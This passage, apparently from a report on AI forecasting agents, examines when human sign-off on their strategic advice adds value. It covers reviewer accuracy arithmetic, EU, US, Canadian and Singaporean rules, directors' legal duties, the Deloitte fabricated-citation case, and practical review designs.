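Human forecasters also learn from the past, and an agent can read this morning's news, so that claim is too strong. A better argument for human review is that people can obtain unpublished facts and may notice when an old pattern no longer applies. Good Judgment reports no test of people and AI working together, and it benefits if customers believe they need both.

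But averaging an AI forecast with a superforecaster's should help much more than averaging it with an ordinary reviewer's. On short-range questions, the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally accurate. When two unbiased forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance unless their errors are perfectly correlated. If each has an error variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the average has an error variance of 0.75. Superforecasters have also shown some ability to correct a good estimate, since they did slightly better than the market prices on ForecastBench.

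The obvious experiment would be to let superforecasters revise a random half of a set of agent forecasts, then score all the forecasts once the outcomes are known. It would be most useful if it included questions without a market price and ran for a year or more.

### Review for accuracy and review for other reasons

A reviewer who can only accept or overrule an agent's recommendations can add more mistakes than she removes, even if she catches most of the agent's errors. Suppose an agent gives the right yes-or-no advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer overrules 60 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 10% of the right ones, which is 90. The number of mistakes rises from 100 to 130. To improve accuracy, she would have to overrule fewer than 6.7% of the right answers. If the agent improves to 950 right answers and she still catches 60% of its mistakes, that limit falls to 3.2%.

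Review can save money even when it makes forecasts less accurate. If each of the 60 mistakes the reviewer caught would have cost $5 million, and each of her 90 bad corrections costs $1 million, she saves the organisation $210 million overall. Review is most clearly worthwhile where the agent's worst mistakes are expensive and the reviewer's are cheap and easy to reverse.

A reviewer's accuracy matters most when she changes the forecast itself. The evidence supports letting her do so if her record on similar questions is at least close to the agent's, or if she knows something important that the agent doesn't. For example, a ministry official may have confidential stock records or have spoken to the plant's manager that morning. Without either, a general feeling that a 35% forecast is too high is a poor reason to lower it. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in settings like theirs, people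 contribute most before the forecast, by choosing the question and gathering the information, and after it, by acting on the answer.

Other kinds of review don't depend on forecasting skill. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay on when organisations should delegate decisions to AI, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues distinguish an AI system's performance from governance requirements such as accountability and legitimacy. A lawyer can stop the ministry from buying the reserve without a legally required tender, even if she knows nothing about the medicine. Patients may accept rationing more readily if an elected minister decided on it and has to defend it in parliament. The lawyer and the minister would still be needed even if an agent forecast better than every superforecaster.

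These reviewers can usually do their work without changing the probability. If the agent advised against the reserve because the agent left out the harm to patients, the minister can count that harm, accept the 35% forecast and buy the reserve. She shouldn't raise the forecast to 60% to make her decision look better supported. Other officials may rely on that number for different decisions, and they can't judge the agent's accuracy from a forecast that someone changed to justify a choice.

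## What do laws and official guidance require of human oversight?

Few laws require anyone to review a strategic forecast, even when much depends on it. The main AI rules protect people whom a system affects directly, for example when it helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. Company law regulates how directors reach their decisions, whatever tools they use.

Two cases show where these rules apply. In the first, the health ministry's agent has produced a confidential forecast of a 35% chance of a stoppage at the overseas plant and recommends buying the reserve. In the second, a company's agent has compared costs and likely demand for three factories and recommends closing one that employs 400 people. The board will vote on the closure next week.

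### What the EU AI Act expects of overseers

The AI Act is binding law in all EU member states. Its definition of an AI system covers software that generates "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so both agents qualify. But the Act's human oversight duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

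Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it or decide not to use it, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, especially if the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, as a forecasting agent does.

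Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't require them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera, where two people normally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it offers little protection to a company that loses money by following bad advice.

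The ministry and the company would be "deployers", organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for a period that suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is too short to judge a 12-month forecast, so deployers would have good reason to keep the logs until the forecast resolves. Both articles rely on trained people to resist automation bias, although even experienced radiologists often failed to.

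### Does the Act cover strategic advice?

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs safety certification, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. That list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections. It doesn't include strategic planning or foresight.

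The ministry's forecast is therefore outside the high-risk rules. The closest entry, critical infrastructure, covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not the supply of medicines. A national medicine shortage could harm far more people than one wrongly refused benefit claim, but the Act classifies systems by their use, not by the total harm at stake.

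The agent could become high-risk if the ministry later used it for another purpose. Suppose the plant does stop, and the ministry has the agent rank patients for the remaining doses. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, so the ranking would probably be high-risk even if it used the same model and data as the forecast. The ministry might also take on duties it doesn't expect, because under Article 25 an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The ministry would then have to ensure that the agent met Article 14's design requirements.

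Confidentiality alone doesn't exempt a health ministry from the EU AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. An agent used only to forecast medicine supplies for the armed forces would be excluded, even if a private contractor ran it. An agent used by a health ministry to plan for civilian patients normally would not be. If the same agent served both purposes, its use would no longer be exclusively military.

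The plant closure is harder to classify. Annex III covers systems intended for decisions about ending employment contracts, and closing the factory would end 400 of them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission interprets the employment category broadly in its draft guidelines of May 2026. But classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and an agent that compares factory costs isn't meant to judge workers. The closure advice is therefore probably not high-risk, though the company can't be certain, because Annex III doesn't limit terminations to decisions about individuals.

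If the company then used the agent to choose which 50 workers to transfer and which 350 to dismiss, there would be little doubt. It would first have to inform the workers and their representatives.

An AI system can still be high-risk when a manager makes the final choice. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a person's formal responsibility does not rule out this classification if the system's output heavily influences how employers evaluate workers. According to McCann FitzGerald, human involvement matters to the classification only if it shows that the system has a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. These interpretations are non-binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave any authoritative reading to the EU's Court of Justice.

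Deployers also have time to prepare, because an amending regulation of 8 July, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, which were due to start in August 2026. Article 14 and the deployers' duties in Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26*. A company that closes a factory in early 2027 could therefore have an agent help choose whom to dismiss without complying with either article, though it would still have to obey data-protection and employment law.

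### The American test: is AI a principal basis?

The main rules for US federal agencies are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Under it, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include individual rights, access to services, human health, critical infrastructure and "strategic assets or resources". An American health department's supply forecast could therefore be high-impact even though it concerns no particular patient.

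Whether the forecast is a principal basis for the decision depends on how the department uses it. If an official buys the reserve because the agent recommends it, the agent's output is probably a principal basis. If she relies mainly on the inspection report and a call to the plant's manager, and uses the forecast only as a cross-check, it probably isn't. Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis, such as diagnosing patients and screening job applicants. An agency that wants to treat one of these as lower-impact must notify its chief AI officer in writing. Supply forecasting isn't on the list, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

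Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. That signature covers the use of the system as a whole, so it could cover hundreds of forecasts. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, let affected people appeal. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

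In August 2026, OPM explained how the "principal basis" test applies to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) encourages agencies to adopt more AI. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally doesn't regard AI as a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. If officials ratify the output without checking the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

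An agency could apply the same reasoning to a supply forecast, although OPM's memo concerns only hiring. Genuine human review would then exempt the forecast from the required testing and impact assessment, whereas under the EU's draft guidelines a human decision-maker doesn't usually change a system's classification. The American approach gives officials a reason to look at the evidence themselves, but it also removes safeguards based on a review that takes time and is easy to claim without doing. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department doubts his agency can keep people in the loop.

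Other federal changes do little to fill this gap. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) concerns contract terms for language models. Agencies must give users a way to report outputs that violate its principles, but reporting a biased answer is a much narrower task than reviewing a decision.

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules. Most of the military and CIA systems described earlier therefore follow separate policies. A June 2026 presidential memo urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). M-25-21 also doesn't apply to a private company's decision to close a plant.

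### Canada, Singapore and the OECD

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. It applies when a department uses an automated system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a permit. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and a person has to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

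The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is advisory, and its recommendations depend on what the system can do as well as whom it affects. It recommends that each agent have a named owner who remains accountable even when the agent acts alone, and that departments pause the agent if ownership becomes unclear. Agents should have read-only access where possible, and their actions should go into a log they can't change. A person should normally confirm any step that sends, publishes or spends something, unless the expected impact is low and the step is trivial to reverse.

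The guide also advises departments to plan how much review an agent will need, who will pay for it and how to prevent reviewer fatigue. It recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand so that the department can compare the results.

A Canadian health department's supply forecast probably wouldn't fall under the Directive, because it isn't a decision about a client. The Directive would probably apply if the department used the agent to assess individual claims for the medicine. The guide is useful even when the Directive doesn't apply. Under its advice, the agent could read reports and draft a recommendation but would need a person's approval before ordering the reserve. The guide tells departments to check separately whether the Directive applies, so following one doesn't satisfy the other.

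Singapore has also chosen guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for businesses and public bodies on 22 January 2026, which Chmura (2026) describes in *Agentic AI*. Under the framework, people remain accountable for what agents do, and organisations limit the agents' autonomy and tools, keep actions traceable to human decision-makers and build in checkpoints. The framework relies on organisations to identify risky actions. Chmura warns that staff may approve large numbers of actions without examining them, and that managers may loosen the controls to save time and money.

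This focus on actions suits agents that move money or change records, but it may not cover an agent that only gives advice. The agent that recommends closing the factory might never contact anyone or change a file, yet 400 people could lose their jobs if the board follows its advice. A company following the Singaporean framework should therefore require a checkpoint before the board relies on the recommendation.

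The OECD's working group on agentic AI in government is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, *Governing with agentic AI* announced that the group would study how governments should use such systems in practice. Its members, who come from governments with different legal systems, agree that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The announcement gives only its authors' views, so it places no requirements on the ministry or the company.

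### What directors must do before closing a plant

AI rules place few limits on a company's board, but directors still have duties under ordinary company law. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts presume that directors made a business decision in good faith and on an informed basis. Someone who alleges carelessness has to show gross negligence, and a bad outcome alone isn't enough because the courts mainly examine how the directors informed themselves.

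The best-known failure is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study and relying largely on the chairman's 20-minute oral presentation. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. A board that closed a factory after spending 20 minutes on an agent's summary would take a similar risk, even if the agent's recommendation was right.

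Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's professional or expert competence.

An AI system doesn't fit easily into that list. It isn't an officer or employee, and Delaware's general definition of "person" covers individuals and organisations but doesn't mention software. Delaware's courts don't appear to have settled whether an AI system qualifies. The company can largely avoid the question by asking an officer to check the agent's analysis and present a report she is prepared to defend. It could also hire the vendor, which is a legal person, as its expert.

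Neither arrangement allows directors to accept the advice uncritically. *Van Gorkom* requires "good faith, not blind, reliance". In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways to defeat the defence, such as showing that the directors didn't rely on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or had no reasonable belief that the subject was within the expert's competence. The last would be the most awkward for the company, because a good tournament record is evidence that a vendor can forecast next quarter's sales, but not that it can estimate what closing the factory would change. The board would do better to rely on the agent for the demand forecast and have people who know the factories estimate the effects of closure.

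In practice, directors are unlikely to pay damages for mere carelessness. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies remove directors' personal liability for breaches of the duty of care, and many did. That protection doesn't cover bad faith, so directors who knowingly ignored a serious flaw in the agent's work could still be liable.

British law has no close equivalent of section 141(e). Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must exercise independent judgment (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). Courts judge a director's care by what they could reasonably expect of someone in that role, and they expect more of a director with greater knowledge or experience. A finance director would therefore struggle to excuse an obvious error in the agent's cost figures by saying she trusted the software.

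The leading case on delegation, *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), followed the collapse of a bank after a trader hid enormous losses. The High Court held that directors may delegate and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and understand the business sufficiently. By this standard, a British court would probably ask whether a board's reliance on an AI agent was reasonable, not whether the agent counts as an expert. Relevant evidence would include the agent's record on similar questions, the checks staff made and the time directors had to challenge the advice. The legal scholar Florian Möslein similarly argues in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018) that directors need a general understanding of how an AI system works, but not of its code.

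Section 172 of the Companies Act requires directors to promote the company's success while having regard to, among other things, long-term consequences, employees' interests and the effect on the community. If the agent compared the three factories only on cost, the board would have to consider these matters itself before deciding on a closure. But the directors owe this duty to the company, so the 400 workers couldn't enforce it directly.

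Employment law may give the workers more protection. A British employer that proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one site within 90 days must consult their representatives about ways to avoid the dismissals. It can't do this properly if the board has already treated the agent's recommendation as final. Although the law was written without AI in mind, it requires the company to listen to people who may know something about the factory that the agent doesn't.

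### The rules compared

| Instrument | Binding force | Trigger | Required human role | Ministry's forecast | Plant closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | A use listed in Annex III, or certain regulated products | Competent overseers who can override and stop the system | Not high-risk, unless the agent later helps decide who gets treatment | Probably not high-risk, unless the agent helps choose whom to dismiss |
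| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies | AI is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | An official accepts the risk in writing, and people oversee the system | Covered if a US agency relies mainly on the agent | Doesn't apply |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binds federal departments | An automated system helps make an administrative decision about a client | A person makes the final decision at the upper two impact levels | Probably not covered, unless the agent assesses individual claims | Doesn't apply |
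| Canada's guide on agentic AI | Advice to federal departments | A department uses an agent | A named owner, and approval of consequential actions | Useful from the start | Doesn't apply |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | An organisation uses agents | Accountable people and checkpoints | A Singaporean ministry could follow it | A company could follow it |
| OECD working group | None | None | None yet | No requirements | No requirements |
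| Delaware company law | Binding law | Directors make a decision | Informed judgment and no blind reliance on advice | Doesn't apply | Applies to a Delaware company |
| UK Companies Act 2006 | Binding law | Directors exercise their powers | Independent judgment and reasonable care | Doesn't apply | Applies to a UK company |

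## What would make a human sign-off more than a formality?

The law does not regulate most strategic advice, so whether anyone examines it properly usually depends on the organisation's own approval procedure. A 2025 case from Australia shows how a document can pass several checks with serious errors still in it.

### Who approved the Deloitte report?

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report of 4 July 2025 cited books and articles that don't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge. Deloitte used chatbots rather than a forecasting agent, but its client, like an agent's user, had to judge AI-assisted advice by its sources.

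The department had approved one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, after Deloitte set out the risks and safeguards, according to a Deloitte letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" citations. After the errors came to light, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw complained in a letter, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI.

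Both Deloitte and its client checked the document. Deloitte's staff had been trained to compare AI output with the sources, and their review caught some errors and missed others. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), has released an e-mail of 1 July in which an official listed twelve problems with the draft, nine involving broken links and three involving page numbers. She flagged footnotes 102 and 103, whose web addresses contained a stray space. In the final version, footnote 101 cites a book that doesn't exist.

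Chris Rudge, an outsider who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the false references when he noticed a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague, that seemed to be outside her field. He identified up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. When a newspaper asked about the errors on 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that they were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the judge's quotation, which was in the main text.

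Rishniw then asked for a "personal assurance" that Deloitte would verify the whole report. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected version on 3 October. Despite a personal promise made under public scrutiny, that version needed further corrections, and the department replaced it on 3 February 2026 (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

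Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may well be true of its findings about the computer code, but it is less convincing for the arguments that cited legal scholarship. Deloitte replaced an invented article about social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office, which suggests that neither article was the original basis for the report's claim.

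The firm also gave two accounts of its checks. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. In an October letter to the department's secretary, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). A client can't tell from these letters whether a sound procedure missed the errors or staff skipped it.

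It was also unclear what Deloitte's approval covered. The *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which Deloitte delivered before the final report, warned that the work didn't follow Australian auditing and assurance standards and gave no warranty of completeness, so a minister who read only the title would have expected more assurance than it offered.

Disclosing the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. In October 2026, Western Australia demanded its A$166,000 back for a Deloitte study of a university merger, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*. The study disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI, but it still contained made-up references. Guardian Australia also found that the study gave A$399 million as the total of two costs that add up to A$659 million. A reviewer could have caught that error before publication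 by adding the two figures.

### How responsibility goes missing

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes one way that accountability fails. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control. She argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and neglected how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

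An analyst who has 20 minutes to approve an agent's forecast is in a similar position. She is held responsible if the forecast turns out badly, although she chose neither the agent nor the deadline.

The Deloitte case fits this description only partly. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story, cites an unnamed source who said the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm. The department's secretary believed that Deloitte had also disciplined staff. A partner who could have ordered a full check of the references had real control and can fairly be blamed. A junior employee given an afternoon to tidy more than 140 footnotes would be a better example of a moral crumple zone, but the public evidence doesn't show whom Deloitte disciplined.

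Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody can fairly take all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and UK regulators now use the phrase for AI systems that pass through several organisations. One firm trains the model, another builds the agent, a third supplies the data and a ministry acts on the result, and each can reasonably say that it relied on the others.

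The Australian department had this difficulty when Deloitte sent it a draft press statement. An official replied that she couldn't approve it because it depended on Deloitte's own assurance processes and assertions. That was sensible, but the report the department had already published largely depended on them too.

Adding signatures can make a review less thorough, because each person may check less carefully if she expects the next one to catch mistakes. To avoid that, each signatory needs a defined task that nobody else is doing, and one person has to be responsible for making sure the tasks cover everything important.

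In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they commonly assign people tasks that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies may do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who oversees it.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and approval through a democratic process. The health ministry, for example, might have to plant errors in fifty old forecasts and show that its reviewers found most of them.

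Requiring approval in advance rightly puts the burden of proof on the ministry, which chooses the system and can afford to test it. But the approval covers only declared uses. The Australian department did assess an AI tool before agreeing to it, and the known errors came from other tools and tasks that it hadn't assessed. Publishing the details of a confidential forecast for public review could also alert the supplier or start a run on the medicine. A ministry could instead publish its test results and its rules for using the agent, without publishing any forecasts.

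Green's argument doesn't remove the need for a named human decision-maker. Parliament can question a minister about why she let a medicine run out, and voters can replace her. People may also be more careful when they know they will have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an unreliable automated aid. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. But the students could check the aid against other instruments. Holding someone accountable for a forecast she can't check would probably make her anxious without making her more accurate.

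### What can a reviewer check in a day?

Suppose the ministry's agent forecasts the supply of 200 medicines every morning. Reviewing each forecast for 20 minutes would take about 67 hours, a full day's work for nine people. A single reviewer would have a little over two minutes per forecast, which is enough to read the number and sign.

She could instead review only the 5% of forecasts that could change a decision. Reviewing ten takes 3 hours 20 minutes. The obvious way to choose them is by how close they are to a break-even point. If a reserve is worth buying when the forecast probability is above 20%, a forecast of 18% deserves more attention than one of 1%.

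This method is weak because it relies on the agent's own numbers. If the agent missed the inspection report and gave 1% when it should have given 40%, the reviewer would never see its worst mistake. The ministry can reduce this risk by also selecting forecasts for review using criteria that don't depend on the agent, such as whether a medicine has a single supplier or no substitute.

A random sample helps find errors that every selection rule misses. If 5% of outputs contain a serious error, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). To raise that to 95%, the reviewer would need to check 59 outputs, which would take almost 20 hours. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half, her chance of finding one in a sample of 20 falls to 40%.

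Sampling is more useful for judging the agent than for protecting any one decision. A sample of 20 from 200 leaves 90% of the errors unexamined on average. But a reviewer who checks five random forecasts a day will have checked 100 in four weeks, and at this error rate those would almost certainly include some errors. Reviewing ten selected forecasts and five random ones takes five hours a day, which one person can sustain.

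Lack of time doesn't seem to explain Deloitte's errors in Australia. At three minutes each, checking whether 140 cited works exist takes seven hours, which is very little work for a A$440,000 contract. Checking whether each work supports the claim would take longer, but the quicker check would have caught most of the errors that embarrassed the firm.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

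Reviewers could record their own estimate before they see the agent's, an approach that has been tried in related settings. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, including one that had them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people disliked the most effective ones. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that, among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an estimate first therefore protects the reviewer's independence, but it improves accuracy only if her own judgement is good enough. It also requires a full assessment each time, so it makes most sense for large decisions.

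Scaling review to the stakes is common in other kinds of risk management, and Canada does it for automated decisions about individuals, but no experiment seems to have tested it for strategic advice. An hour of review is worth more when it could prevent a €30 million mistake than a €30,000 one. Reversibility matters as much as size. A €4 million contract that the firm can cancel after three months for €300,000 needs less review today than one it can't cancel, provided someone puts the cancellation date in the calendar. The agent shouldn't set the level of review, because if it underestimates a loss, it will also send the decision to a less careful reviewer.

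Approving facts, probabilities and values separately is also untested as a procedure, but there is a good reason for it, since each requires different knowledge. A welfare-law specialist recognised a false book citation at once, while an official without that background was checking whether the links worked. One case proves little, but it suggests that an organisation should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject as well as their seniority. The drawback is that three approvals involve more people, and someone still has to check whether the parts fit together.

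A second AI system is a weaker check than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. It helps most if it runs on another developer's model and does its own research. For factual checks, simpler software may be better. A library catalogue doesn't share a language model's tendency to invent books, and a spreadsheet would have added up the Western Australian costs correctly.

A log of overrides and outcomes makes it possible to check later whether reviewers' changes helped, though it doesn't improve a decision on the day. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) draws on such records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scored the risk to children and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. By comparing the displayed scores with corrected ones, the researchers found that staff were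 less likely to follow the algorithm when its score was wrong.

This is also the best evidence here for giving reviewers the authority to refuse. Staff went against faulty recommendations even though some overrides needed a supervisor's permission. They had their own information from the calls and case files, so the result may not apply to someone who sees only the agent's report. Authority also means little if refusing is much harder than agreeing, since most tired reviewers will approve if approval takes one click and refusal takes a ten-page memo. The organisation should decide in advance what happens after a refusal, because doing nothing can also do harm.

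An organisation could plant errors in an agent's forecasts to see whether reviewers notice them, much as airports already insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. This would help distinguish a reviewer who approves everything because the agent is good from one who has stopped reading, which even a complete log can't do. The organisation would have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on the forecasts.

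### An approval record for the supplier decision

The manufacturer in the earlier example depends on a single foreign supplier. Its agent forecasts a 20% chance of a long stoppage in the next 12 months, which would cost €30 million. The agent recommends a €4 million contract with a second supplier.

The firm's analyst writes down a forecast of 12% before opening the agent's report. A trade lawyer then checks the five sources that moved the agent's forecast most and finds that the agent treated a draft export-control bill as law. Correcting this error lowers the agent's forecast to 16%, still above the 13% break-even point.

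The head of operations finds a more serious mistake in the forecast, which covers the wrong period. The second supplier needs a year to get ready, so it can't prevent a stoppage in the next 12 months. Neither checking the probability nor testing the agent's accuracy would have revealed this.

The firm therefore needs a forecast for the second year, after which it expects to stop using the component. The analyst again forecasts first, giving 13%. The agent's forecast is 18%, and that of another vendor's agent, which runs on a different model, is 15%. The head of operations puts the chance that the second supplier will be ready on time at 80%. That makes the break-even probability 4/(0.8 × 30), or about 17%, so only the first agent's forecast is high enough to justify the contract.

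The chief executive refuses to sign it. Instead, she approves a first stage that costs €300,000, keeps the second supplier on schedule and lets the firm cancel after three months, by which time the legislature should have voted on the bill. She also asks what six months' stock would cost. The agent had left out that option, though it was the only one of the firm's two original plans that could help in the first year.

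| Part of the decision | What the person approved or found | Name and role | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 12% for the first year and 13% for the second, both saved before the agent's forecasts were visible | P. Lindqvist, analyst | 2 hours |
| Facts | Five main sources checked; draft bill mistaken for law, now corrected | J. Weir, trade lawyer | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Probabilities | Second-year forecasts of 13%, 15% and 18%, passed on without averaging | P. Lindqvist, analyst | 30 minutes |
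| Effect of the action | No protection in the first year; 80% chance of readiness for the second | H. Costa, head of operations | 1 hour |
| Values | Average cost is a fair measure because the firm could survive a €30 million loss; customers' own losses left out | S. Adler, finance director | 30 minutes |
| Decision | Full contract refused; €300,000 first stage approved; price of stock requested | M. Brandt, chief executive | 45 minutes |
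| Reasons to reconsider | The bill passes, or a checked second-year forecast rises above 17% | M. Brandt, chief executive | Within three months |
| Outcome | Score each forecast when its period ends, and record whether the second supplier was ready | P. Lindqvist, analyst | After 12 and 24 months |

The checks before the decision take a little over six hours of staff time. Because that time is recorded, a later investigator could spot a rushed approval. The record would have shown if Brandt had approved the contract after two minutes or if Weir had opened none of the sources.

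The record also makes it easier to assign blame fairly. If a stoppage in the second year costs the firm €30 million, Brandt can't claim that the agent decided, and Lindqvist doesn't have to answer for a contract she had no power to sign. If Weir had missed the error about the bill, the mistake would have been his, but the directors would also have had to ask whether 90 minutes was enough time to find it.

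Staff can still turn the record into a formality. Lindqvist could look at the agent's number on a colleague's screen and enter something close to it. Software can keep the agent's report locked until she saves her estimate, but it can't ensure that she thinks the estimate through. Her results over many decisions are better evidence of whether she does. If her estimates almost always match the agent's and she rarely finds a planted error, her sign-off isn't giving the firm a second opinion.
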